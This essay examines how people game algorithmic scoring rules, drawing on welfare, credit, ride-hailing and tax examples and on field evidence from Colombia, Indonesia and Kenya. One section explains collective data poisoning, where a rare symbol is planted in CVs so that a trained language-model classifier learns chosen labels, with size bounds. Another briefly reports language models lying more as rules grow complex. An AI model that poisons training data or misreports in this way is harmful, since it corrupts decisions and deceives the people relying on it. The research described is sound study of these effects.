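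A rule can also discourage people from doing what is good for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who examined a tool that child welfare officials used to estimate the risk to children. The tool counted a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argued that families might avoid such help for fear that officials would label them high-risk.

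## The case for gaming as self-defence by citizens

A family that avoids food stamps to keep its risk score low is gaming the child welfare tool, since its children are no safer. Many people would still find it hard to blame the parents. If the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger, the parents are protecting themselves against a bad rule. Some scholars go further and argue that gaming can be legitimate wherever a rule is wrong and people have no good way to change it.

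### A right to game

The legal researcher van den Boom (2026) presents the boldest version of this view in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that people whom an algorithm assesses for insurance, health care or welfare should be free to work out how it scores them and adjust their behaviour. Van den Boom calls this a "speculative legal artifact", an invented right meant to make people think about what protection they need, and does not propose it as a right that courts could enforce.

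"Gaming" here has a broader meaning than usual, which includes testing a system to find its flaws and changing one's behaviour for the better. Van den Boom prefers the word to "contesting", which implies that a fair procedure exists. People game a system when the official procedures are closed to them, incomplete or untrustworthy. The law already accepts that experts may attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and Van den Boom would extend this to the people the system is used to judge.

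The paper describes a hypothetical driver whose insurer sets her premium using a tracking device. A dashboard shows that hard braking makes up 35% of her risk score, night driving 25%, speeding 20%, high-risk areas 15% and mileage 5%. A simulator shows that halving her hard braking would cut her premium by 15%. If braking less sharply makes her a safer driver, the change is a real improvement, so the example supports publishing the rule more than it supports deceiving the insurer.

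Van den Boom accepts that the right needs limits. People who know that an insurer investigates only claims above a certain amount might inflate smaller claims to just below it. The right would apply only to high-stakes scoring where a company's claim of trade secrecy hides inequality rather than protecting innovation. This test fits companies better than public authorities, which usually defend secrecy as a way to prevent fraud.

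### Who draws the line

Malte Ziewitz of Cornell University studied consultants in Britain who help websites rise in search results. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises his findings and recalls a 2011 scandal involving the American retailer J.C. Penney. The retailer had climbed Google's rankings before the holiday season because many irrelevant pages linked to its site. After *The New York Times* exposed this, Google pushed J.C. Penney far down its results.

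Google publishes guidelines on good and bad optimisation, but the consultants' work often fell between the two. Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a large retailer. Ziewitz concludes that talk of "gaming the system" wrongly sorts users into good and bad, when working out what is acceptable is a normal part of dealing with any system that ranks people. His later research, *Interrupting Platforms*, examines how loopholes have shaped Google Search and notes that the industry now also helps clients appear in chatbots' answers.

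A benefit claimant can face the same uncertainty. If she has to state on a form how far she can walk, and the distance changes from day to day, she may wonder whether it is honest to describe a bad day. The agency that judges her answer saves money by refusing her, so its view of what counts as gaming is not neutral. But even though people negotiate where gaming begins, some positions are better than others. For example, links that give searchers no information about a shop make search results worse for them, whoever writes the guidelines.

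### When gaming makes decisions more accurate

The best argument for self-defence is that gaming does not always cause an error. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* points out that people who change their features to get a favourable decision cause an error only if they did not deserve that decision. The library family's purchase, for example, caused no error. This argument does not depend on sympathy for the person who games.

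Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, and 300 of them deserved the award. Whether gaming helps depends on who does it.

| Deserving people who adjust | Undeserving people who adjust | Wrong refusals left | New wrong payments | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 50% | 50% | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 140 | 260 |

When both groups are equally likely to adjust, errors increase because most of the people refused did not deserve the award. Gaming reduces the number of errors only if deserving people are more than 7/3 times as likely to adjust as undeserving ones. Whether gaming helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment, the middle case is an improvement, since total harm falls from 900 to 800.

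Deserving people are more likely than undeserving people to adjust when the change is easier for them. A claimant with a real back injury can get a letter from their doctor, while a healthy claimant would have to find a doctor willing to lie. Ticking a different box on a form is equally easy for both. Undeserving people may gain more from the same move if they have better advice or if more of them are just below the threshold.

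Whether gaming helps also depends on how strict the rule is. In the benefit example, people with true scores of 50 or more deserve the award, and anyone can add up to 20 points. If the agency sets the threshold at 65 and nobody games the rule, it wrongly refuses 15% of applicants. If everyone does, it pays everyone with a true score of 45 or more, and only 5% of its decisions are wrong. With a threshold of 55, the error rate is 5% if nobody games the rule and 15% if everyone does. Gaming therefore helps when the threshold is more than ten points too high, which is half the number of points people can add.

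An authority that expects gaming may set such a threshold on purpose, as the benefit agency did when it moved from 50 to 70. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that does this faces less manipulation by unqualified people but more by qualified ones. An authority that uses such a rule can hardly blame deserving applicants for gaming it. But some deserving applicants may be unable to game it. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that a rule can work perfectly for people who adjust easily and still may wrongly refuse those who can't do so easily.

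### Changing what a model learns

People can also act together to change the rule itself, if the decision-maker trains its model on their data. One person's record has almost no effect on a model trained on thousands, but a coordinated group can teach the model a new pattern. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a group must be to do this.

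Suppose a group of freelancers wants a job platform to recognise them as web developers. They all insert the same unusual symbol in their CVs and, if they can, label those CVs "web developer". A model trained on this data learns to associate the symbol with web development, so it will give that label to people who use the symbol later.

Let α be the group's share of the population and ξ the share of ordinary records that already contain the symbol. The success rate *S*(α) is the chance that a person who adds the symbol gets the label. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the main bound as

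*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

In a set of 100,000 records, a group that supplies 1% contributes 1,000 records with both the symbol and the label. If one in 1,000 of the other records also contains the symbol, that adds only 99. The symbol therefore appears mostly alongside the label in the model's training data, and the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 90%.

Rearranging the formula shows that a group of size ξ/(1 − *S* + ξ) is enough to guarantee a success rate of *S*. For 90% success, the group needs about 9% of the population if the symbol appears in one ordinary record in 100, but only 0.1% if it appears in one in 10,000. A small group can therefore succeed by choosing a rare enough symbol. This version of the bound assumes that the firm learns the best possible classifier from the data and that group members can change their labels as well as their text.

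Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs, using a language model that assigned up to ten computing skills to each. They inserted a rare dash-like symbol every 20 words and trained the model more than 2,000 times under different conditions. When they changed both text and labels, they could control the model's predictions by altering fewer than 125 CVs, less than 0.5% of the training data. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the CVs that already had the target skill. Even then, they could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but not make it the top prediction.

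Benefit claimants would find this harder, because officials decide which past claims to label as valid. A planted symbol would also help everyone who used it, deserving or not. Another strategy in the paper fits self-defence better. In it, the group makes the model ignore a feature, such as a sensitive demographic trait. The less that feature adds to the prediction, the smaller the group can be, but its members must again be able to change labels.

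A group also has to persuade people to join. Suppose complete success is worth £100 to each member, joining costs £20, and outsiders get half the benefit. Joining pays only once the group's success rate exceeds 40%. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, joining never pays. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a group may need outside investment until it is large enough to sustain itself.

Later work shows that such coordination can be fragile. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that a group twice the size of another can do worse if its members make four times as many mistakes in following the plan. Groups may also act on the same system with different aims. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examines how this affects the model, and notes that earlier studies considered only one group and assumed that its size alone determined its influence. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic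 Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others, and checks them on synthetic and US Census data.

A group may want such guarantees in advance because changing data can put its members at risk, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) notes. The paper finds that a group's absolute and relative size both matter, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable. In an example from *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (2024), other people change their data on behalf of one rejected person, which works better than if that person had changed their data alone.

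### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing drivers have used coordination outside the laboratory. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. A driver who logged off alone would only have lost a fare, but together the drivers could change the live data that set the price, without needing to retrain a model.

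The drivers' case for self-defence is that they lack other protection. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why gig platform wage theft is a governance crisis*, an employer who set pay so opaquely and dismissed people so arbitrarily would face legal trouble, but platforms avoid this by classifying drivers as contractors. Sax and Wang (2025) note in *From threat to opportunity* that drivers with low scores may get fewer passengers or lose access to the app. But passengers, who had not set the drivers' terms, paid for the drivers' tactic.

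Benefit claimants have less leverage than platform drivers, because a platform loses business when its drivers log off, while an agency saves money when people stop claiming.

### What tax law allows

Tax law has long distinguished evasion from avoidance. Evasion means concealing income or lying about it, and is illegal. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to owe less tax while keeping to the letter of the law. In a British case reported in 1936, the Duke of Westminster had replaced his gardener's wages with payments under a deed, which, unlike wages, he could deduct from his taxable income. The House of Lords allowed it, holding that people are entitled to arrange their affairs to reduce their tax.

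By analogy, parents who claim to own a hundred books when they have twenty are evading the school's rule, while parents who buy eighty more and leave them in boxes are avoiding it. *Strategic Classification* counts only the second as gaming. The tax distinction depends on whether the method is honest, not on whether the person is deserving. A wealthy duke can avoid tax lawfully, while a claimant who lies to get an award she needs may be committing an offence.

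Governments responded to avoidance with rules based on its purpose. Since 2013, British law has let the tax authority cancel the tax advantage of arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Britain has a similar rule for means-tested benefits. If a claimant gives away savings to qualify, officials treat her as still having them, but she may use savings to pay off debts or make reasonable purchases.

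Slee (2019) argues in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* that algorithms need supplementary rules of this kind, which he calls "guardrails", to stay accurate. Guardrails let an authority publish its formula without having to accept every trick that satisfies it, but they give claimants less certainty. For example, a woman who gives money to her daughter before claiming has to guess how an official will interpret her motives.

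Anti-avoidance rules are also one-sided, because they let officials depart from the formula when it is too generous to someone but not when it wrongly excludes someone. An authority that wanted to treat both errors alike would also let officials depart from the formula in the claimant's favour.

### What gaming costs other people

When places are limited, someone who gets one by gaming a rule takes it from someone else. If a council has 100 homes and a wrongly excluded family games its way onto the list, another family misses out on a home. The list becomes more accurate only if that other family did not belong on it, and the family that games the rule cannot know whether it did.

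Defenders can reply that many benefits go to everyone who qualifies, so correcting one claimant's error takes nothing directly from another. Collective action need not do much harm to others either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studied how music listeners could coordinate their playlists to steer a service's recommendations, and found that other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. But a music service can promote another song with little harm to each listener, whereas moving one applicant up a housing list pushes others down. Even a benefit without a fixed number of places comes out of public money, and a government that spends more than it planned may tighten the rule for everyone.

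Gaming may also help the people who can afford advice. Sax and Wang report that FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit score, sells reports for $19.95, or $59.85 for data from all three major credit bureaus. Buyers learn how each part of the score applies to them and can use a simulator to test 24 possible actions. Sax and Wang argue that a company selling such help has a reason to keep its system obscure, since nobody would pay to understand a transparent one.

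An authority could offer the same information for free, as van den Boom's imagined dashboard does. That would remove the fee, but people would still differ in how much time and skill they had to use the information. If undeserving applicants had more of both, free information could still make decisions less accurate.

A different objection is that people should contest a bad rule openly. A successful challenge may change the rule for everyone, while gaming it usually helps only the person who does it. Gaming also hides the error. If a deserving applicant with a recorded score of 45 raises it to 50, the agency's files show a correct decision, and officials have no reason to suspect that the score is wrong.

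This objection is weaker when people cannot find out why they lost or cannot wait for an appeal, which is the situation van den Boom has in mind. The imagined dashboard also lets the driver contest the rule by requesting a review. It warns her that the "North Industrial" zone raises her premium and may disadvantage people who live or work there. If she took another route home instead, her own premium might fall, but the insurer would still charge more to everyone who could not avoid the zone.

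## How much people game when they know the rule

In the benefit agency example, everyone who could gain by inflating their score did so. If only one in ten of them had done so, the agency would have wrongly paid 2% of applicants instead of 20% with a published threshold of 50, and it would have had little reason to hide or raise the threshold. Some of the best evidence on how many people actually respond comes from Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, where economists studied what happened when people learned something about the rules that decided who got money or services.

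### Colombia: officials learn the formula

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities sent interviewers door to door to give each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits such as food for the elderly. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that turned answers into scores, but each municipality processed its own interviews. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

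*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Before the formula came out, the scores showed no consistent break at 47. From 1998, many more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, showed no such break. The formula itself did not create the break either. The questionnaire allowed about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the number leading to each score did not jump at 47.

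Camacho and Conover then recalculated each score from the recorded answers to see how the scores had changed. Most matched the recorded scores, so the cheating had mostly happened in the answers, which the software converted into a score as usual.

Next they looked for families whose answers almost exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months where such families were most common, which gave them about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all scored 31, with the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

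Families may have cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children for the interview. But thousands of families in different neighbourhoods are very unlikely to have given the same answers independently, and a supervisor would probably have noticed. The evidence therefore points to local officials more than to families.

Local politicians had a motive, because families who got health insurance might reward the mayor's party with their votes. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around elections. After the formula came out, the break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close. In the six months before an election, a one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in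 the size of the break. Camacho and Conover found no such link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. The break was somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or where more community organisations could monitor officials. In the published version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the bunching at 47 "corrupt behavior" but describe the earlier timing of interviews as merely strategic.

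Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. That is equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have belonged to poor families that the formula had wrongly excluded, in which case the officials corrected an error. Camacho and Conover raise this possibility but could not test it, because they did not know what each family deserved.

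The study compares the years before and after the formula's release, with no comparison group of municipalities that never saw it. Around the same time, families were learning that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which gave mayors a stronger reason to lower scores. Even so, the break is very unlikely to have appeared at exactly 47 in 1998 for some unrelated reason.

The study cannot show how claimants would have behaved if the government had given them the formula and kept town officials from handling the data. The officials who cheated knew the formula and controlled the records, and an ordinary claimant can do much less with the same knowledge. The government wrote a new formula for its second round of interviews, which began in 2003, and kept it secret. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in that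 round.

### Indonesia: visible questions and a secret formula

Indonesia also uses interviews about people's homes and possessions to decide who gets benefits. Households know the questions, but the government has never released the formula. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether merely asking about a possession changes what people own or say they own.

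The researchers persuaded the government to add two questions to its 2015 census of 25 million poorer households and to randomly vary which two each of the country's 34 provinces got. For the first question, households in some provinces had to say whether they owned a flat-screen television, and those in others how many rooms their home had. For the second, some had to say how many active SIM cards they had, and others whether they had a modern toilet.

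The census took place every three or four years, and 26 of the 29 questions about possessions in the 2011 version reappeared in 2015. A household could therefore expect to be asked about televisions again, which gave it a reason to put off buying a television. Households could not have known that the secret formula used none of the added questions.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%, lower. The government did not use this survey to award benefits, but some households may have feared that it would. A year later, the difference had largely disappeared. Asking about the other three items had no detectable effect on reported ownership in either year.

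To find out whether people had really gone without televisions, Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm whose data covered 85% to 90% of sales of large flat-screen sets. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to reduce ownership by 15% in six months. They did not fall, and the data ruled out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the decline in reported ownership was therefore misreporting. Phone company records showed no fall in SIM cards either, although these estimates were less precise.

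Households may have been most tempted to lie about televisions. Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the government's formula with the new questions included, and found that denying a television could raise a household's chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide than rooms or a toilet, which an interviewer walking through the house will see. If this explanation is right, people had a rough idea of what affected their eligibility without seeing the formula.

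Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Colombian study. But every province's formula was secret, so the experiment cannot show how much more people would have gamed a published one. It also measured what people said in a later survey, where no benefit was at stake, rather than how many lied in the census itself.

Banerjee and colleagues contrast Indonesia's formula, which uses 34 features of homes and possessions, with the window tax that Britain imposed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The tax was simple and public, and people boarded up their windows to avoid it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that governments may favour complicated formulas partly because they distort behaviour less. A formula with 34 features might be hard to game even if it were published, but none of the provinces had a published formula.

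### Kenya: people paid to look richer

An experiment in Kenya comes closest to testing the effect of publishing a rule. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that base lending decisions on how they use their phones, and some have learned to exploit this. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender approved loans and took $30,000 from it in one day.

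A team of economists could not legally lend money, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones and gave them weekly challenges. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses that you are a high-income earner". Other challenges rewarded people whom the app classified as intelligent, for example. Nobody could become much richer or more intelligent in a week, so anyone who succeeded in changing the app's classification did so by gaming it.

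The economists first measured how hard it was to change each kind of phone use. In some weeks they paid people the same amount regardless of what they did, to see their natural behaviour. In other weeks they offered a random reward for one action, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Like Hennessy and Goodhart, they assumed quadratic costs, so a person who earns β for each action will do β/*c* more of it, where *c* measures how quickly the effort grows as the person does more. If a reward of one cent per text leads people to send about 29 more texts a week, *c* is 1/29, or about 0.035.

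That is roughly what the experiment found for sending texts. The estimate for making calls was 0.48, so the same reward would bring only about two extra calls. Receiving calls was harder still to change, at 1.11, because someone else has to make them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The next step was to build these costs into the rule. For a rule with one feature, the method chooses the constant α and the weight β that make the average of

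(*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*))²

as small as possible. Here *y* is the payment a person ought to receive and *x* is their natural behaviour. A standard method leaves out the β/*c* and so expects people to carry on as before. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, differences in people's ability to game are a reason to put less weight on features that are easy to change. The robust rule for guessing income therefore relied much less on texts sent than the standard rule did, and only slightly less on calls.

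| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (*c*) | Weight in standard rule (cents) | Weight in robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Finally, the economists used both kinds of rule to pay people. They told some participants only what the app was trying to guess, and showed others the full formula in plain words, with a calculator for working out what each change would earn. The table gives the typical error across all the challenges, where error is the gap between what a rule paid someone and what it should have paid.

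| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The published robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, so an authority that switched to the robust rule when it gave up secrecy would avoid more than half of the loss. The robust rule's own error rose by about 11% when it was published. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported a loss of about 8% for the robust rule, which the 2025 version replaces.

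These estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that put the loss anywhere from about 11% to 35% for the standard rule and from about 1% to 18% for the robust one. For the income rule alone, the sample was too small to tell the two published versions apart. Phone use was also a poor predictor of what the app was guessing, and explained only about 3% of the differences in income. The experiment therefore shows how gaming affects rules that already predicted poorly, and a rule that predicted well would have more accuracy to lose.

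It is also hard to say whether real applicants would game more or less than the participants did. The participants were invited to change their behaviour and risked nothing by doing so, whereas a benefit claimant who gives false information may face prosecution. But each challenge lasted less than a week and paid a few dollars. Claimants have longer to learn from one another, and some could pay an adviser.

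An authority could not easily run weeks of paid trials before setting every rule. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) test a cheaper method, which is to ask people in a survey how much they would change their behaviour for a given reward. The answers were a poor substitute. Across seven kinds of phone use, the experiment found that the hardest to change was about 100 times as hard as the easiest, but the survey answers implied a ratio of only about 1.5. Under their model, a rule based on the survey would still have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence.

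### When people respond less than the theory predicts

The Kenyan participants gamed the standard rule much less effectively than the economists' model predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 after publication, about twice what it would be if nobody responded to the rule, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, which gave people less to exploit, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13.

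People also sometimes changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. When the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes went against what it rewarded, whereas 75% went the right way when participants could see it. Many of the individual estimates were too uncertain to mean much, but the pattern suggests that people gamed the formula better when they could see it than when they had to guess, and that they still made mistakes even with a calculator.

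The college admissions survey by Ebrahimi and colleagues helps explain why. People often misjudged how much each feature mattered, although a chart showed them the weights. Even when the weights were similar, some put extra time into whichever feature had started lowest.

Some people mistakenly give up when they could have passed, or try when they have no chance. Others spend effort when they would have passed anyway, stop just short of the threshold, or do more than they need to.

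A rule that assumes people calculate perfectly can do harm. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe two errors. In over-defence, a decision-maker raises a threshold to stop gaming that never happens, and so refuses people who deserved to pass. In under-defence, people change more than the decision-maker expected. The paper traces both errors to well-known biases. For instance, people who dread a loss more than they value an equal gain may not think the effort worthwhile, while those who exaggerate small chances may try too hard. The theory shows that these errors are possible, but not how common they are among applicants for a benefit.

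The benefit agency makes fewer errors with a threshold of 70 than with a threshold of 50 if more than half of the applicants who could gain by gaming would do it. Suppose that a share *r* of them game the rule, whatever their true score. With a threshold of 50, the agency wrongly pays that share of the applicants whose true scores are between 30 and 50, so 20*r*% of its decisions are wrong. With a threshold of 70, it wrongly refuses the applicants with true scores between 50 and 70 who don't game the rule, so 20(1 − *r*)% of its decisions are wrong.

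| Share who respond | Errors with threshold of 50 | Errors with threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

None of the three field studies gives a value for *r*. The Indonesian result comes closest, since about one television-owning household in seven seems to have hidden its set from the survey. If the share of benefit claimants who responded were no higher than that, raising the threshold would do far more harm than good. But claimants would have a real award at stake and would know exactly how many points they needed, so the share could be much higher.

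### What AI assistants change

An AI assistant could prevent many of the mistakes people made in these studies. Given the weights in the admissions survey, a language model could work out the best use of ten hours in seconds. It could also tell a claimant which feature is easiest to change and whether the change would be worth making. As more people use such help, their responses should come closer to the perfectly calculated ones that the theory assumes.

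Assistants also make some changes easier, especially to text that people submit. An applicant can, with little effort, have an assistant rewrite a cover letter or personal statement to suit a published scoring guide. Features that depend on other people are harder to alter. In Kenya, people found it harder to change the calls they received than the calls they made, and an assistant cannot examine a claimant's back and sign a medical report. An authority that publishes its rule would therefore do well to rely less on polished writing and more on evidence from third parties.

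A rule can still work when gaming gets easier if it becomes equally easy for everyone. Suppose an assistant halves the effort needed to gain a point in the benefit example, so that applicants can add 40 points instead of 20. If all applicants use it, the agency can correct for this with a threshold of 90. If only half of applicants use it, at least 10% of decisions will be wrong whatever the threshold. If the assistant makes gaining points effortless, everyone can reach the maximum and the agency learns nothing from the score.

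Halving the cost of a point would double applicants' total spending. With a threshold of 70, a fifth of all applicants spend an average of 0.5 each to reach it. With cheaper points and a threshold of 90, two-fifths of all applicants spend the same average amount.

*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) offers some early evidence on how AI agents respond to a published rule. An EU directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, how much each one matters and how workers' behaviour affects the decisions. Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan, each a language model whose only goal was to maximise its own net income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to areas where it wanted more cars. Wang and Fielbaum gave the drivers no rules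 in some simulations and, in others, gave them the rules in as much detail as the directive requires.

Knowing the rules made the drivers more cooperative. They declined about 80% of the offers when they didn't know the rules, but only about 25% when they did. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% when it chose where to send drivers by reacting to trips it had just lost, but left profit unchanged when it planned ahead using a demand forecast.

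When only some drivers used AI and the rest followed the platform's instructions, the effect on the rest also depended on the policy. AI users mostly took fares from the other drivers under the reactive policy, but under the forecasting policy they served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride. The drivers were equally selfish in both simulations, which supports the case for designing rules that reward useful behaviour.

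The study only partly matches the benefit agency's problem. Accepting an offer to drive across town helps the platform, whereas inflating a score does nothing for the agency. The agents also had no memory, so they could not learn from experience as a firm of benefit advisers would. Wang and Fielbaum cite other work suggesting that AI could have mixed effects. In a 2026 study by Hoshino and colleagues, language models mostly reported truthfully in systems where lying brought no advantage, but did so less often as the rules became more complex. In a trading experiment that the AI company Anthropic reported the same year, people with stronger models systematically did better. If the same happened with benefits, the quality of a claimant's AI assistant could affect the decision.

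### A trial of disclosure

A randomised trial in which an authority discloses a formula it actually uses would settle how much people game a rule they know. In Kenya, the economists chose at random who saw the formula, but they had invented the rules themselves and the prizes were small. Indonesia had a real census but kept the formula secret, and Colombia gave a real formula to officials everywhere at about the same time.

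A government could randomly assign its districts to four groups and explain the formula only to local officials in the first, only to claimants in the second, to both in the third, and to neither in the fourth. Comparing the groups would show whether gaming increases more when claimants learn the formula or when the officials who handle their records do. The districts would have to be large or far apart, because news of the formula would otherwise spread between them.

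The agency would also need to know what people deserved. Independent inspectors who did not know which group a district was in could visit a random sample of applicants before and after the disclosure and check their circumstances. They could then tell which answers were false, which reflected real changes, and which of those changes made people more entitled. They should visit people the agency refused as well as those it paid, because a published formula might help deserving applicants correct errors or encourage them to apply.

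Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong when the formula is secret. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%, the government would have to check about 3,800 cases in each of the two groups it compares, and more if errors cluster within districts. That is a modest number for a national benefit program. The trial should run for several years, because the effect in Indonesia faded within a year while the break in Colombia's scores kept growing.

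A government may hesitate to run the trial because it cannot make a formula secret again once people have seen it. It could reduce that risk by using a formula it already plans to replace. If it has already decided to publish, it could release the formula to districts in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting.

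## Whether secrecy keeps decisions accurate

People can try to game a secret rule by guessing what it rewards, although the main argument for secrecy assumes they cannot game a rule they do not know. Lenders hide their credit-scoring formulas, for example, but borrowers still find plenty of advice online about how to raise a score. Secrecy does little to prevent gaming if the guesses are good, and bad guesses may lead people to change the wrong things and get decisions they did not deserve.

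In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) measured how much publishing a rule hurts its designer by dividing the designer's loss when the rule is public by the loss when it is secret. They assumed that people can respond strategically only to a public rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In their model, each person sees other people's features and the decisions they received, infers a likely rule, and chooses the best response to it. The decision-maker keeps secret a rule built to withstand gaming, and hopes that people's guesses will be close enough for the rule to work as designed.

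The "price of opacity" is the rule's error when people respond to their guesses about it minus its error when they respond to the published rule. If this difference is positive, the decision-maker would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

### How a small misjudgement spreads

Suppose the benefit agency adopts the gaming-robust threshold of 70 but keeps it secret, and every applicant believes it is 60. As before, people with true scores of 50 or more deserve the award, and nobody will add more than 20 points to their score.

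| True score | Share of applicants | Response | Agency's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 40% | Do nothing | Refuses, correctly |
| 40 to 50 | 10% | Raise the apparent score to 60 | Refuses, correctly |
| 50 to 60 | 10% | Raise the apparent score to 60 | Refuses, wrongly |
| 60 to 70 | 10% | Do nothing, expecting to pass | Refuses, wrongly |
| 70 to 100 | 30% | Do nothing | Pays, correctly |

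The agency wrongly refuses everyone from 50 to 70, or 20% of applicants. It would make no mistakes if it published the threshold, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. Applicants spend as much in total as they would under the published rule, but nobody who spends anything gets an award.

A closer guess would not help if it were still too low. If everyone believed the threshold was 69, people would stop at 69, and the agency would still refuse everyone from 50 to 70. Overestimates do less damage. If everyone believed it was 72, the agency would wrongly refuse only the 2% of applicants between 50 and 52, who would think they could not get the award.

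Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people for whom the decision depends on whether they respond to their guess or to the real rule. In this example, the set is the applicants from 50 to 70. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the set is accepted if the decision-maker publishes the rule and rejected if it stays secret.

Secrecy therefore creates an error for each person in the set who deserves a yes and corrects one for each person who does not. It can correct only errors that the published rule would have made. If the set contains a share *E* of the population and the published rule's error rate is *e*, the price of opacity is therefore at least *E* − 2*e*, which is positive whenever *E* is greater than 2*e*. For example, if a published rule is wrong about 6% of people, secrecy must make decisions less accurate if it changes the outcome for more than 12%.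 Below that level, it could make them more or less accurate.

In a simulation with scores that followed a bell curve, people needed only about 30 observations to guess a rule that agreed with the real one in nearly every case. But even with far more observations, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points. People who change their features aim for exactly the threshold they estimate, so they fail if their estimate is even slightly too low.

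### Borrowers who learn from their friends

Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend money to one another. They used six features that borrowers could change, including the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries, and treated borrowers as creditworthy if Prosper had graded them B or better. They then simulated how borrowers would respond to a rule produced by Hardt and colleagues' algorithm.

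When the simulated borrowers knew the rule, it was right about 84% of the time, which is as accurate as an ordinary classifier would be if nobody responded to it. When they had to guess the rule from a few observations, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. With 4,096 observations each, far more than a real borrower is likely to have, it was still about 4 points lower. At around 1,000 observations, most borrowers changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped short of the threshold.

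Creditworthy borrowers with few observations suffered most, because the secret rule rejected roughly half of those whom the published rule would have accepted.

Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also let each borrower learn from the loan requests of friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged. Prosper had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule and made a change that led to a refusal. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too much.

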